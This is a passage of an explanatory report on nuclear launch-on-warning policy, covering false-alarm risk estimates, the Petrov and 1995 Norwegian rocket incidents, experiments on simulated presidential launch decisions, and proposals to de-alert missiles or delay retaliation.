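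Later work has described more possible routes to nuclear war, but neither study discussed here provides a new rate of false alarms. In *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) identify fourteen scenarios and collect sixty historical incidents, but decline to calculate a probability because it would require "considerable guesswork". Analysts would need to know how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about whether any came close. Two of the three had helped to build the 2013 model. A study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory treated this kind of modelling, historical case studies, expert judgment and complex systems theory as complementary.

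### Which results hold up

The absolute probability of a mistaken launch is therefore uncertain by a factor of hundreds or more, and any single yearly figure mainly reflects assumptions about how the leader would behave. Comparisons between policies are more reliable because the least certain inputs often cancel out. Moving from five minutes to ten divides the number of unresolved alarms by the same factor whether there are ten alarms a year or a thousand. The risk of a mistaken launch falls by that factor too, whether leaders would launch one time in three or one in a hundred, as long as extra time does not change that chance.

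The benefit depends on how quickly officers work. If they take two minutes on average, the extra five minutes cut the number of unresolved alarms by a factor of twelve. If they take six, the factor is only a little more than two. With the mixture of ordinary and stubborn alarms described earlier, it is about four. More time reduces the danger in each case, but least for the alarms that are hardest to disprove.

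Waiting for a second sensor would also still reduce the risk, though by less than Marsh estimated. Even if a fault imitated both sensors once in 200 years, false alarms would meet the two-sensor standard about 200 times less often than the one-sensor standard, which she estimated they meet once a year. This holds only while officers insist on two physical sensors. If they let political tension substitute for one of them, as Blair believed NORAD's procedure allowed, most of the one-sensor risk would return in a crisis.

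## What do people do when they have minutes to decide?

Defenders of launch on warning count on human judgement to catch false alarms that fool the sensors. How often that judgement would fail may be the least certain number in the models, and nearly all the evidence is indirect. This indirect evidence comes from officers who judged warnings but could not order a launch, and from volunteers who played the president or answered surveys.

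### What a president would see

After the short briefing from the head of US Strategic Command, a president could consult whichever advisers had joined the call in time. Officers prepare the strike options long in advance, and a military aide who stays near the president carries them in a briefcase. The president can launch without anyone's consent and can also reject every option. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, worries that advisers might not mention that the president can reject them all, and that a president under stress might forget it, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*.

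An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that leaders' ability to stay calm in a crisis has mainly prevented nuclear use. Few leaders have had to stay calm over a missile warning. Most accounts of human judgement stopping a false alarm rely on two incidents, only one of which involved a head of state.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, since they would need the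 remaining time to decide how to respond. He reported the warning as a false alarm.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the warning false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would not yet have risen above their horizon when he decided. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds. Petrov said he had been far from certain, and that colleagues with more conventional military training would probably have passed the warning on as genuine.

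It is hard to establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts credit him with doing so. He could not launch anything. If he had confirmed the attack, his superiors would have had to persuade the Soviet leadership, and they could have waited for the radars, which would have found no missiles. The danger was smaller still if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union had no launch-on-warning posture. If Blair was right that the Soviet posture depended on launching early, a confident but mistaken report from Petrov would have used up much of the time the leadership had to decide. Most of the detail also comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. The incident is good evidence that an officer can reject a convincing computer report under pressure, but much weaker evidence of how the Soviet leadership would have responded to one.

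### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising in stages on a path like that of an American submarine missile. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A single missile could not disarm Russia, but it could have been meant to blind the radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack.

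The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was switched on, and he spoke by telephone with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. In Blair's account, officers established about eight minutes after the launch that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. They had good reasons to doubt that it was an attack, since no other launches followed and relations with Washington were fairly friendly.

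Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some observers suspected him of exaggerating to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya. Specialists disagree about whether the activated briefcase meant that Russia's leaders were weighing a launch or only that the system had opened a line between them, as designed. If it was only the latter, the episode hardly tested Yeltsin's judgement, because the officers resolved the alarm before he had to choose.

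### Why a record of restraint proves little

A few false alarms could pass without a launch even if the risk of launch were high. If leaders would launch on one in ten of the serious false alarms that reached them, the chance of five passing without a launch would be 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Even ten alarms without a launch would be consistent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, with a launch rate as high as 26 percent. The public record contains one case, or perhaps none, in which a leader had to decide whether to launch. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers dismissed the alarms before a leader had to decide.

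Those officers had an easier task than a president would, because somebody else can still correct an officer who wrongly calls an alarm false. A president would lose the silo missiles for good by declining to launch during a real attack, and could not undo a launch on a false alarm.

None of the alarms came during a direct military confrontation such as the Cuban missile crisis. Relations in 1983 were hostile, but neither side was preparing for an imminent war, and in 1995 relations were better than they had been for decades. This matters because, in the 2013 model, an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Paul (2026) argues that mental shortcuts become particularly troublesome in crises, when information is incomplete and the stakes can distort judgement.

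The record is also biased, because a false alarm that ended in a large nuclear war might have left no historians to include it. Anyone able to study the subject would therefore find a record of alarms that ended well, however dangerous they had been. This bias weakens the limits on yearly risk that analysts derive from decades without a mistaken launch. How much to discount the record is debatable, because a mistaken launch of a few missiles would probably have left plenty of historians to write about it.

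### Playing the president

Weiner and Moritz Kütt, of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, tried to observe the decision directly by building a virtual-reality simulation in which the player is president during a missile warning. They ran it with Princeton students and Washington policy professionals from September to December 2021, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, the project's page at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The biscuit is the card that holds the president's identification codes.

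*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes the opening of a virtual reality simulation in which the player acts as president. An alarm sounds, an officer takes the president to a secure facility, and a clock starts counting down from fifteen minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that without a decision before the clock reaches zero, "we will lose our entire ICBM force". The player can choose among three recommended attacks, the smallest of which would cause between 5 and 15 million casualties. If the player hesitates, the voice becomes more insistent.

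A journalist who tried the simulation describes more of the script in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, on the website of ISPR, a society for research on virtual presence. In the scenario, sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, and officers had high confidence that the missiles were heading for the United States, most likely for the silos. The national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the aide with the briefcase had orders to say nothing.

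*Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of an interview with Weiner, reports that two thirds of the participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. The *Financial Times* reported 90 percent. The figures may describe different groups or versions of the study, so the safest conclusion for now is that a clear majority launched. Weiner thinks people in a crisis fall back on the language and habits of the institutions around them, so they focus on saving the missiles rather than on how many people would survive.

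The published information omits much of what a reader needs to judge this result. The project page does not give the number of participants, and Weiner (2024), in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, describes one experiment and two controlled observations without explaining what the experimenters varied between groups. According to the project page, results would appear in 2024. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, instead deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, asked the archive to withhold them until December 2025, and listed no related publication. Without results for each group, people outside the project cannot tell whether the policy professionals were more cautious than the students.

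The script also pushes players towards a launch. A commander stresses the loss of the missiles, no adviser argues for waiting, and all three recommended options are attacks. Global Zero, the disarmament group that helped to fund and design the simulation, opposes launch on warning and says in *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that it wanted "to force people to grapple with the consequences" of American strategy. A defender of the present posture could fairly object that the designers built the result into the scenario. Weiner could reply that a real briefing might sound similar, since the commander's job is to present strike options while the missiles can still be saved, but outsiders cannot check which of them is right.

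Even so, the result bears on Barrett and colleagues' assumption that a leader who received a serious false alarm in a crisis would launch half the time on average, which looked far too high. In the simulation, two thirds of players launched on a warning of that kind. They were not presidents, and no one would die if they chose wrongly, so their launch rate is a poor estimate of what a president would do, but it makes it harder to assume that the true figure must be close to zero.

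### The menu of options

In a survey experiment that Weiner described to Scientific American, more people declined to launch when their choices explicitly included not launching than when they saw only strikes with different death tolls. The difference came partly from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that these people had wanted to refuse but had not thought of it. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente add in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that most participants chose some form of retaliation when the option not to launch was missing. Neither account gives percentages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

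The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues report much fuller data on a different decision in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott et al., 2026). They asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Participants could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. The researchers varied the number of American soldiers who would die if the war continued, and told some participants that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and others that it would kill 2 million.

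About 70 percent of all choices were to continue the ground war. But support for the smaller strike rose from 13.8 percent when the scenario did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. More than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers. An earlier experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, on which this one builds, found 56 percent support for the smaller strike with only 20,000 soldiers at risk, so support varies a good deal between studies.

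The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first seen only the larger strike, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, because the smaller strike now looked like a lesser evil. One participant called it "kind of like a bargain". Among those who had first seen only the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Adding a milder option therefore raised support much more than adding a harsher one. This is concerning because military plans usually offer a president a range of strikes.

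Considering the problem a second time did not reliably make people more cautious. When participants saw all three options, 59 switched from a nuclear strike to the ground war, but 208 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike. Because the options had also changed, we cannot tell from these numbers what extra time alone would do.

None of this work isolates the effect of a deadline. Slovic's participants faced no time limit and no incoming missiles, and the accounts of the simulation do not mention a comparison group with unlimited time. The argument that haste makes nuclear decisions worse relies on research about other decisions. Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions serve people well in ordinary life but may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. The Khaleej Times reports that other scholars objected to this kind of extrapolation when the neuroscientist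 Moran Cerf proposed applying his experiments on climate bets to nuclear risk.

### Are volunteers a guide to presidents?

Presidents differ from survey participants in ways that could make them more cautious. They have had briefings on the options, they would be responsible for the deaths, and they would know that the enemy could fire back. Iran had no nuclear weapons in the Iran survey's scenario, but a president who launched at Russia would risk the destruction of the United States.

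Differences between individuals may matter more than the average, because only one person makes the decision. Slovic and his colleagues scored participants on eight attitudes that they associated with a wish to punish, such as support for the death penalty. Those with the highest scores were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those with the lowest. Some of the questions also measure political conservatism, so the scores may reflect more than a wish to punish. Petrov's remark about his colleagues suggests that officers differ in similar ways. A safeguard that depends on one person's temperament will therefore vary in strength as different people hold the job.

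### Why trained people might wait

Defenders of the present system also have good evidence. A real president would not face an insistent voice alone. Warning officers know how their sensors fail and rehearse these procedures constantly, and they rejected the false data of 1979 and 1980 within minutes. The president can also ask whether the radars agree or whether the submarines could still retaliate, which they usually could.

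False alarms also tend not to look like a planned attack. Petrov's satellites reported only five missiles, which would have given a leader little reason to hurry even if they had been real. The American alarms of October 1979 and June 1980 did not resemble a planned attack either. The simulation of November 1979 did look like a large attack, but the working sensors showed no such attack.

This protection is weakest when a small attack might be aimed at the command system. The Norwegian rocket alarmed Russian officers because one missile could have blinded their radars. A few missiles fired from a submarine near Washington would raise the same fear and leave the least time to judge whether the pattern made sense.

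How much advisers help also depends on what they say in the minute or so they have. Daniel Post, a co-author of the Iran study, used to advise on nuclear strikes at Strategic Command. He told Scientific American that just listing options could raise the chance of nuclear use by "making one look better than another". He and his colleagues warn in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* that advisers could manipulate a leader's choice without intending to. An experienced commander might be the person most likely to recognise a false alarm, but might also present the decision as a choice between strikes.

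## What has been proposed to give leaders more time?

Most critics of launch on warning would rather give the president more time to decide than rely on calm and good advice to make better use of the few minutes available. Some of their proposals change only the rules for ordering a launch, so a president could adopt or cancel them almost at once. Others would alter the missiles so that crews would need hours, days or weeks to fire them. The most drastic would keep submarines away from enemy coasts or get rid of the silo missiles.

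| Proposal | Delay it creates | Time needed to undo it | Can another state check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No launch before detonation | Until the first warhead explodes | Minutes | No |
| Decide under attack | A few hours | Minutes | No |
| Safing switches in the silos | Up to half a day for the whole force | The same | Only by visiting silos |
| Blocked lids, or parts or warheads removed | Days to weeks | The same | Partly, by satellite and inspection |
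| Submarines kept far from coasts | About 18 more minutes of warning | Several days at sea | Hardly |
| No silo missiles | No silos left to save | Years | Yes |

Most of these delays are advocates' estimates. The figure for submarines is the difference between the ICBM and submarine flight times in Marsh's examples.

### Taking the option out of the war plan

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), David Wright and two colleagues ask the United States to remove every launch-on-warning option from its war plans, without waiting for Russia to do the same. Officers would then have no such option to offer a president and no reason to announce a deadline for launching the silo missiles before they are destroyed.

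Dropping plans to launch before impact could matter even if no president ever intended to launch early, because preparing for a fast launch puts pressure on both the president and the officers who assess warnings. General Lee Butler, the last head of Strategic Air Command, said planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. Wright and his colleagues cite a 2015 report by a Global Zero commission of retired and serving officers and security experts. It reportedly found that warning staff in two false alarms took eight minutes to sort out confusing data, about twice the time allowed, and lost their posts for it. Officers would have less reason to hurry if nobody planned to launch before impact.

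But changing the plan would leave the missiles as ready to launch as before. A president who panicked could still order one of the remaining strike options, and crews could carry it out within minutes. Other governments could not see the change, and a later president could reverse it just as quietly. For these reasons, Wright and his colleagues also want to disable the silo missiles.

### Waiting for a detonation

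Phillips, the physician who wrote about the terminology of launch on warning, proposed a stricter rule in a 2002 paper for Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation. The missiles would stay on alert, but nobody could launch one in retaliation until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack. Elsewhere he called this "No Launch Before Detonation".

He also described how it could work without much delay. If officers judged a warning to be real, they would tell the launch crews to prepare and would contact the president, as they do now. The president would then decide whether to retaliate if the attack turned out to be real, and choose a strike option. In the version that the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons published, the crews would then receive perhaps half of the launch code. Automatic bomb alarms near military sites and large cities would report any explosion to the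 command centres, which would send the rest of the code. Phillips thought the missiles could leave within about a minute of the first detonation. If no explosion came around the predicted time, the crews would stand down without further orders.

The president would still have to decide quickly, but a mistaken decision would do no harm if the warning was false. Phillips's rule would give officers about ten more minutes to disprove the warning than Blair's timeline allows, and if they failed, the absence of any explosion would show that the warning was false. The rule works even for an apparent submarine attack, in which a president might have no time to think.

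Phillips's rule, which allows a launch only after a nuclear detonation, would prevent a launch caused by a sensor error, a computer fault or a harmless rocket. Phillips notes that the Norwegian rocket of 1995 carried no warhead, so it could not have triggered a Russian launch under his rule even if it had strayed over Russia. But the rule would not prevent a launch in response to a real explosion that was not part of a large attack. If a single armed missile were launched by accident, its detonation would meet the condition, and a president who had already approved a large strike might have no chance to reconsider. A conditional order would therefore have to specify how many explosions, and in which places, would trigger the strike. Phillips estimated that his rule would remove about 90 percent of the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, but he gave no calculation.

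The bomb alarms could also be wrong. According to Phillips, defects in an early American alarm network caused at least one false alert. To cause a mistaken launch, a false explosion report would normally have to coincide with a false missile warning, which is unlikely unless one fault caused both.

Another risk is that crews might confuse an order to prepare with an order to fire. A former maintenance technician at a bomber base in Plattsburgh, New York, told Phillips that during an alert in November 1961, crews first received a code telling them to take off and bomb their targets, and only afterwards the correct one, which told them to wait with their engines running. No bomber had left by then. The story depends on one man's memory, but it helps to explain why Phillips wanted to split the launch code, so that a crew that misread the first message would still be unable to fire.

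Phillips argued that a president could not simply telephone Moscow to check a warning, because the hot line connected the Pentagon with the Kremlin rather than the two presidents, and messages needed translating. A government that was really attacking would also have prepared a reassuring answer.

Phillips thought one country could adopt his rule alone, with no treaty or inspections. He preferred that nobody verify it, because a potential attacker who was unsure whether the rule was in force could not plan around it. He argued that a change by one country would cut the risk of accidental war from false warnings by about half. That assumes the two countries contribute equally to the risk, but a country with less warning of a submarine attack probably contributes more. Two American studies from 1999 instead recommended that Washington and Moscow give up launch on warning together. One was a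 Brookings Institution book to which Blair contributed, and the other was by a committee coordinated by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute.

### Ordering a response that can be cancelled

Phillips's rule applies to every warning, whereas Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, proposed an option for a president who cannot tell whether a warning is real. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, calls it "decide under attack". The president would order a retaliation to begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers that had already taken off and any surviving ICBMs. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

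Winnefeld wanted to keep a president from launching on a false warning or failing to answer a real attack. From watching many exercises, he thought a president would very likely be uncertain during the critical minutes. A president who believed the only choices were to launch now or do nothing might make either mistake. The delay would also let a president who survived a real attack change the response after learning more about it.

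Under Phillips's rule, launch crews who heard nothing more would stand down, whereas under Winnefeld's, forces that heard nothing more would attack. Winnefeld's version protects better against an attack that destroys the command system, but it carries a small risk that a president will order retaliation on a false warning and then be unable to cancel it.

Winnefeld considers that risk minuscule because several unlikely events would have to coincide: a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command system or the death or incapacity of a president with no successor available. This reasoning is sound if the failures are independent, but one cause could produce several of them. On the night of the Plattsburgh alert, a small fire at a relay station in Colorado cut every supposedly independent line between NORAD and Strategic Air Command. Strategic Air Command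 could not rule out an attack, so it alerted its bomber crews.

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, support Winnefeld's idea but concede that an attacker might fake a warning on several systems, wait for the president's order and then disrupt communications. They reply that if the warning was false, no bombs would have fallen, so other means of communication would still work during the hours of delay. The 1961 incident also supports this reply, because Strategic Air Command radioed a bomber near the warning base in Greenland, the crew contacted the base, and Strategic Air Command learned that there had been no attack.

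How much the proposal reduces the danger depends on whether it replaces launch under attack or is added to it. Winnefeld would add it, and would still let a president who was certain of an attack launch immediately. He wants the delayed option to be public, so that adversaries know killing the president would not prevent retaliation. His version would help when an alarm is in doubt, but a false alarm that everybody believes, the most dangerous kind, could still lead to an immediate launch. Falcone and colleagues would replace launch under attack with the delayed response, which would also protect against that kind of alarm.

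They also suggest that a president could ready the land and submarine missiles while keeping the bombers on the ground, to limit the risk of escalation if the warning was false. Otherwise, a few hours of preparation could alarm the other side, even if the president fully intended to cancel.

### A switch in the silo

Rule changes depend on people following them under pressure, but a physical change could prevent a quick launch even if a president ordered one. The easiest physical change is "safing" the missiles, which uses equipment already installed in American silos.

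The two officers who launch Minuteman missiles sit in an underground control centre several miles from the silos, where they monitor and control ten missiles. To protect maintenance workers, each silo has a safety switch that breaks the circuit that would ignite the first-stage motor. When a worker activates it, the crew can still see the missile's condition but cannot fire it. To put the missile back on alert, someone has to drive to the silo, climb down and reset the switch.

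Maintenance crews needed no more than two days to take 450 missiles off alert in 1991, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Blair estimated that enough crews could do the same in about half a day and return the missiles to alert just as quickly. If a crew needed two hours per silo, including the drive, it could reset six in twelve hours, so resetting today's 400 missiles in that time would require about 67 crews. Half a day is the delay for the whole force, and the first missiles would be ready long before the last.

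A delay of even a few hours would outlast any false warning of an ICBM attack. The switch would also protect against dangers other than false alarms. The Global Zero commission worried that an attacker might tap into the thousands of miles of cable linking the control centres to the silos and send a launch command, but a safed missile could not launch in response. In October 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut off a control centre at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming from fifty missiles for nearly an hour. Blair was concerned that during that time the control centres could not have detected or cancelled an unauthorised attempt to launch the missiles.

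Other governments could not tell from outside whether anyone had turned the switches. Wright and his colleagues therefore present safing as something the United States could do on its own, perhaps as a first step towards an agreement with inspections.

The plan by Wright and his colleagues would leave submarines on alert. In 2016 the United States had about as many warheads on submarine missiles ready to fire as on silo missiles, and crews could launch them within about fifteen minutes of an order. Wright and his colleagues accept this because submarines at sea are under little pressure to launch their missiles before an attack destroys them. Phillips objected to partial measures of this kind. He thought one nuclear weapon was enough to start a full-scale war, so both sides would have to take all their nuclear weapons off alert.

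The two positions address different dangers. Disabling the silo missiles removes most of the problem if a president would launch mainly to avoid losing them. It does not prevent a launch by a president who fears that the president and the communications may not survive the next few minutes, because submarines can also launch quickly.

### Lids, guidance sets and warheads

A state would have to make its missiles harder to return to launch readiness to gain days instead of hours. Phillips listed several ways to do this. Engineers could pile earth and rocks on silo lids, so that only heavy machinery could clear them, or drain the hydraulic fluid from the mechanisms that open the lids. They could remove batteries, gyroscopes or guidance systems from the missiles. Russia could disable the sliding roofs of the garages where it keeps some of its mobile missiles. The most thorough method is to remove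 the warheads and store them elsewhere.

The methods that take longest to undo are often the easiest to verify. A satellite could detect a mound of earth on a silo, and inspectors could confirm that a missile had no warhead. It would be harder to confirm that a gyroscope had been removed without opening the missile, which its owner would not want foreigners to do. Phillips thought it would be extremely difficult to verify such measures on submarine missiles, because submarines survive by hiding.

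He also thought that de-alerting, unlike the rule changes, would require both countries to have similar delays. If one could restore its missiles in a day and the other needed a week, the faster one might be tempted to strike first. American and Russian missiles, warheads and launch procedures differ, so matching the delays would take long technical talks and probably a treaty, which either country's legislature could reject. Phillips supported de-alerting as a goal, but he expected it to take years and wanted to end launch on warning immediately.

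A delay of weeks protects against a false alarm no better than a delay of a few hours. Longer delays have other uses, such as giving governments time to talk during a crisis or giving inspectors time to notice that a country is preparing to launch.

### Two plans for whole arsenals

Two well-known plans combined several of these measures. Blair and two Princeton arms control specialists, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, published the first in *Scientific American* in November 1997. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* proposed that the American president act first and invite Russia to follow. It called for safing the Minuteman missiles, lowering the readiness of submarines, putting the most powerful Trident submarine warheads into storage, and removing the warheads from the MX, then the newest American silo missile.

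Those last two measures were meant to give the leader in Moscow more time. The MX and the powerful Trident warheads were the American weapons best able to destroy Russian silos, so they gave Russia the strongest reason to launch early. Disabling American missiles protects Russia from a mistaken American launch. It also makes Russian leaders less afraid of losing their own missiles, and so less likely to launch by mistake.

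The 1999 Brookings book proposed a similar process in stages. The two countries would first give up launch on warning as a policy and then take matching steps to extend the time needed for a launch to days, weeks or longer.

The second plan came from a 2015 Global Zero commission chaired by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command. It recommended that the United States and Russia drop launch on warning from their plans and exercises, then take their missiles off alert in stages over about a decade. Cartwright later argued for ending launch on warning in a *New York Times* article with Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general.

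Cartwright had told the Senate that launch-under-attack pressure "severely hobbles presidential decision making". An earlier Global Zero report, produced under his chairmanship in 2012, called for forces that would give leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat. The commission favoured keeping missiles off alert at all times because it was concerned about cyberattacks, a risk nobody could yet measure.

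A phased plan partly answers Phillips's worry about symmetry, since each country could stop if the other fell behind. But some missiles would stay on alert for years, and a false alarm during that time could still lead to a launch. That danger would be smaller if both presidents had really dropped launch on warning at the start.

### Moving submarines, or giving up the silos

Keeping missile submarines several thousand miles from an enemy's coast would give the other side nearly as much warning of a submarine missile attack as it has of an ICBM attack. In the 2013 fault-tree model, this change cut the risk of a mistaken launch by two thirds or more.

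This proposal leaves the missiles, war plans and crews unchanged. But a country could quietly reverse it within a week, since a submarine travelling at 20 knots covers 3,000 nautical miles in about six days. An agreement could not easily include inspections, because revealing the submarines' locations would make them vulnerable. The proposal also would not address an apparent ICBM attack or stealthy cruise missiles.

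Getting rid of silo-based missiles (ICBMs) would do the most to give leaders more time. A president with only submarines and bombers would not have to decide whether to launch missiles before an attack destroyed them in their silos. William Perry, a former defense secretary, said in 2015 that ICBMs were "simply too easy to launch on bad information". Satellites and inspectors could confirm that a country had destroyed its silos, and rebuilding them would take years.

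Winnefeld shares the concern about false warnings but wants to keep ICBMs in case a technical fault disables the submarine missiles or their warheads, and to preserve the option of an immediate response. Union of Concerned Scientists researchers suspect that the Air Force also has a bureaucratic reason to defend high alert. If the missiles came off alert, people might ask whether the country needed them, and the Air Force would lose much of its nuclear role.

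Leaders would still fear a strike on Washington even if the United States scrapped its silo missiles. Only a pre-arranged or delayed response, or a reliable successor, would reduce that fear.

### What Washington and Moscow did in 1991 and 1994

Governments have already tried some of these measures. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and sent their nuclear weapons to storage. Crews who had been able to take off within fifteen minutes would need up to a day. He also ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles taken off alert immediately, and maintenance crews turned their safety switches.

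Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October, announcing that the Soviet Union would take its bombers off alert, store their weapons and remove 503 ICBMs from daily readiness. Neither country waited for a treaty or inspectors.

This is the best evidence that large forces can come off alert quickly. But the two presidents mostly chose missiles that their governments were already preparing to scrap under the START treaty, which they had signed that July. The newer American silo missiles, the Minuteman III and the MX, stayed on alert. The episode therefore shows that safing works in practice, but it is much weaker evidence that governments would do it to missiles they intended to keep.

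In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at each other. American crews aimed their missiles at the open ocean instead. If a technical fault had launched one, it would probably have fallen into the sea.

The pledge did almost nothing to reduce the risk from launch on warning. A president who believed a false alarm would order a strike on real targets, and launch crews would set those targets within a minute or two as part of the normal procedure, so the pledge gave leaders no extra time. It did protect against some accidental launches, but neither government could verify the other's target settings, and Blair argued that a Russian missile launched without new instructions might revert to its wartime target.

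### Votes and treaty language

Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed at the United Nations for lower alert levels. In 2007 a group that included New Zealand, Chile and Switzerland introduced a resolution calling for steps to reduce the operational readiness of nuclear weapons, including taking them all off high alert. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 124 votes to 3, with 34 abstentions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN c'tee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against, China abstained and Russia did not vote. The British ambassador, John Duncan, said states had already done a lot of de-alerting and should concentrate on the number of weapons instead.

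By the mid-2010s more than 160 states supported the resolution in the General Assembly, but Russia had joined the three Western powers in opposing it. Two of these four opponents held almost all the missiles on high alert. Such resolutions are not binding, so the large majorities have had no direct effect on the missiles.

The most recent broad vote on nuclear disarmament was on a different text, a Japanese resolution that calls on the nuclear powers to carry out their disarmament obligations. The General Assembly adopted it on 3 December 2026 by 148 votes to 6, with 23 abstentions, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' announcement, *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026). Countries that voted for it do not necessarily support taking missiles off alert.

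The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five nuclear powers undertook to negotiate disarmament, have come closer to a joint commitment. At their 2000 review conference, they agreed that concrete measures were needed to reduce the operational status of nuclear weapons. In 2010, the nuclear powers agreed only to consider other states' interest in reducing it further. Neither text gave a deadline, a launch time or a method of verification.

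The 2026 review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so it added no agreed commitment on alert levels. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without an agreed final document, so the cautious wording of 2010 is the last that all the members accepted.

In 2016 China stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and its military was debating whether to put some on alert. Wright and his colleagues argued that year that if the United States took its own silo missiles off alert, Chinese leaders might decide against it. The United States kept its missiles on alert, so the idea was not tested, and the Pentagon believes that China has since moved towards early-warning counterstrike. American restraint might not have changed China's decision, since China also feared American missile defences and precise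 conventional weapons.

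## What would deterrence lose by waiting for a detonation?

A president who waited for a nuclear explosion before launching could ignore almost any false alarm. Defenders of prompt launch say this would weaken deterrence, because an enemy who expected American missiles to stay in their silos until the first explosion could plan to destroy them there. How much deterrence would weaken depends on what survived the attack, and above all on whether anyone could still order retaliation.

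### Empty silos

Harold Brown made the basic argument in 1970. An attacker who fears that the silos may be empty risks using many of its best warheads for nothing and still facing the full American reply. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, made a similar argument at about that time. According to the National Security Archive, he thought the Soviet Union could detect that the Minuteman force was able to get "off the ground in time", and that this could deter a first strike. He wanted the president to have an option between firing everything and riding out the attack, such as launching 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities.

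The idea also had support outside the government's planning staffs. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government science adviser, saw launch under attack as a way to strengthen deterrence. In a winter 1979–80 article, he examined whether it could make up for the vulnerability of the Minuteman silos.

Current defenders make the same case. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, argues that the option complicates an enemy's targeting because the enemy might expend thousands of warheads "for no apparent military gain". Adam Lowther and Derek Williams, in War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, say the option is meant mainly to influence an adversary's thinking and only secondarily to save missiles. They think it works because President Putin "does not know if he will strike empty silos".

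Several defenders of launch on warning don't expect a president to use it. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, reports that former senior officers told him the United States would ride out even a massive attack. He writes that "the inevitability of a response is far more important than its immediacy". The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* (2021) points out that a president can wait for the weapons to explode and still retaliate. On this view, the option is valuable because an enemy cannot rule it out.

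If so, a promise to wait for a detonation would weaken deterrence less than it first appears. As long as crews could still fire within minutes, a Russian planner could not be sure that a president would keep the promise under attack. Phillips counted on this uncertainty when he proposed his rule against launching before a detonation. The same uncertainty would also limit how much the promise reassured Moscow.

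Defenders also credit prompt launch with a benefit that comes from the silos themselves. Michaela Dodge, writing for NDU Press (2025), notes that the ICBMs are spread over five states and that an enemy would need many warheads to attack them. It would need them even if no president ever launched early. Launch under attack adds the chance that those warheads would hit empty silos.

### Cheap, or a better deterrent?

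Frank von Hippel, the Princeton physicist who helped write the 1997 de-alerting plan, had called low cost the main advantage of launch under attack. Costlow replied that a force off alert would be just as cheap, so cost could not explain why administrations of both parties had kept the missiles ready.

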